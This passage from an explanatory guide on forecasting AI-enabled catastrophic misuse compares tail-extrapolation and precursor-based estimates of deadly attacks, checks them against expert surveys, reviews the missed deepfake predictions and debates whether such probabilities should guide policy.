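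The fit has to allow for the hidden events. Under the usual formula, their absence would make the tail look thinner, raising the exponent from 1.4 to 1.6 and cutting the estimate for 1,000 deaths from 0.09 to 0.02. Even a successful test would provide little evidence about attacks that large, because the curve predicts 2.4 incidents equivalent to at least 100 deaths, and any count from zero to six would be consistent with that.

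If the precursor estimate is right, ten years of records should contain about 20 serious plans, in two of which the group acquired materials. Six or more acquisitions would be surprising. But the expected number of groups that also make a working weapon is only 0.2, so the later stages remain untested.

Next, the analyst should refit the model using only earlier years and forecast the later ones. The forecast should beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend continues. These rules can be hard to beat. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants did no better than either rule on the 38 questions with known answers.

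Cybercrime losses will provide a similar test. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate, they will reach $26 billion in 2026 and $86 billion in 2031. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert's forecasts for 2031 are below this trend, at $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

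The analyst should then change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attacks a year with at least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| **Tail extrapolation** | **0.09** |
| 1,100 or 1,850 incidents instead of 1,500 | 0.07 or 0.12 |
| Exponent of 1.6 or 1.2 | 0.02 or 0.38 |
| Only the 15 deadly attacks | 0.0009 |
| **Precursor estimate** | **0.0004** |
| Chances at three stages all halved or all doubled | 0.00005 or 0.0032 |
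| One group in ten is highly skilled | 0.0067 |
| Groups try again and learn from failure | 0.073 |

A better count of unrecorded incidents would barely improve the tail extrapolation, because the result varies by less than a factor of two across the plausible counts. Finding out which incidents were attempts to kill could change it by a factor of 100. For the precursor estimate, the most useful evidence would be about what groups do after a failure.

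### Comparison with expert forecasts

The last check is to compare the result with an estimate based on other evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys on AI and biological risk are one candidate. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

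Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. In fact, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

In a later survey, forecasters made the opposite mistake. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

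The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That figure may be out of date, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat trial with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

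The median also does not show how widely the answers varied. The middle half of the first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range almost as wide as the gap between the two illustrative estimates.

A 0.2% chance is about 0.002 outbreaks a year. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people must be at least as common as attacks that kill at least 100,000. The precursor estimate of 0.0004 attacks a year at the 1,000-death threshold is therefore consistent with the survey only if AI-assisted attacks account for at most a fifth of these outbreaks. That is possible, because the survey also covers laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. The tail extrapolation is much higher than the precursor estimate at 1,000 deaths, but it gives only 0.00015 attacks a year at 100,000 deaths. It cannot represent an epidemic that keeps spreading.

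Righetti's model gives annual risks of a similar size. But he co-wrote the July 2025 survey, and his model also relies on expert judgement, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two unrelated studies would provide.

Other forecasts seem to agree with one of the illustrative estimates only because they define harm differently. The Metaculus forecasting page *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) also lists a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will kill at least 1,000 people or cost at least $200 billion before 2032. As of October 2025, that implied about 0.08 events a year, close to the tail extrapolation's 0.09. But this forecast covers malfunctions, not attacks, and could come true without any deaths.

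In FRI's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, which could include a collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

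It is also hard to know which forecasters to trust. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while the experts gave it 24.6%. But forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

AI models now produce such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several models update their estimates of catastrophic risk every week. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other questions. The models can also read the human forecasts when they search the web, so an analyst should not treat their estimates as independent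 of those forecasts.

### What happened to the predicted deepfake crisis

Deepfakes allow a rare comparison between an expected AI catastrophe and the harm that followed. Before the 2024 national elections, researchers and officials warned that fake videos of politicians could decide the results. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case of a fake video deciding an election.

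Other harms grew instead. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Criminals cloned voices to defraud families and companies, and deepfakes of students and teachers spread through more than 500 South Korean schools. Of 389 research papers on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures. Only two focused on sexual images made by victims' peers or on fakes spread through private messages.

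The absence of an election crisis in 2024 is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. If the true chance of a crisis had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of the year passing without one. It is also very hard to prove that a single video changed a result. Raza's finding covers only video, and the most often cited possible exception is a fake audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election.

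Preparation might also have prevented the crisis. Raza replies that journalists and ordinary users, not detection software, exposed most of the known fakes. That is a good reason not to credit the software, but the warnings may have made journalists more alert. When a forecast leads people to take precautions, we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the forecast was right.

The study gives better evidence about which harms analysts overlooked. The first widely known deepfakes, in 2017, mostly put celebrities' faces into pornography without their consent. That early misuse was a better guide to what followed than the election scenario. This is a reason to compare a list of expected catastrophes with new misuse records every year, though one example can't show how often small harms predict later ones.

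### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say these estimates are guesses because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory to work from. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, using well-understood physics. AI misuse does not meet the conditions for this kind of tail extrapolation.

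A forecaster's past record cannot show whether their estimates for very rare events are accurate, because scoring rules barely penalise overestimates of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

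Their argument is weaker for an attack that kills 1,000 people, because attacks of roughly that size have happened and investigators can observe the early stages of a plot. But the estimate is still hard to test, because four years without such an attack are likely even under very different rates. The probability is 68% if the true rate is 0.09 a year and 99.8% if it is 0.0004.

One reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the frequency of attacks that kill 1,000 people. If each life saved is valued at $14.2 million, the safeguard is worth its cost only if such attacks would otherwise happen more than 0.014 times a year. A regulator who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the attacks are rarer than that.

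Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 blog post, adds that a number is clearer than a word like "unlikely" and does not imply any more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on figures nobody can justify.

That is a strong objection to acting on a single unexplained figure, but anyone who refuses to estimate the risk still has to make a judgement about it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probability. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and an estimated range can help identify such policies. A safeguard that halves the frequency of attacks for $2 million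 a year is worth having at either 0.09 or 0.0004 attacks a year. If it also stops ordinary break-ins, it may be worth having even if no such attack ever occurs.

### Reporting the estimate

A good published forecast includes its range and the reasons behind it. After a worker at a Siberian laboratory died, reportedly of plague, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0%. Sentinel cited the lack of further known cases and the availability of antibiotics, but also mentioned the possibility of an antibiotic-resistant strain (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). Readers can therefore tell what news should change the estimate.

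The illustrative precursor estimate could take a similar form.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI-assisted attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, per year |
| Range | 0.00005 to 0.07; 0.0004 if groups get one try at each stage |
| Dominant assumption | Whether groups that fail can try again and learn |
| Data cut-off | Plots known by 30 November 2026 |
| What would change it | Several groups recovering quickly from failed tests, or a trial in which AI helps many novices complete laboratory work |

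The range includes the hypothetical regulatory limit of 0.01 attacks a year, so the analyst should say that the evidence does not show whether developers meet it. Quoting only 0.0004 would wrongly suggest that they do.

Sometimes an analyst should not give an estimate at all. Warning signs include:

- Nobody can define or count the attempts, so the rate has no denominator.
- The data leave the prior unchanged, and no other evidence supports it.
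- Adding or removing one doubtful case moves the whole range from one side of the limit to the other.
- The model failed to predict the events the analyst held out, and nobody knows why.

The analyst can still publish the upper bound from the years without an attack, along with a list of the barriers that stopped known plots and any evidence that AI is weakening those barriers.
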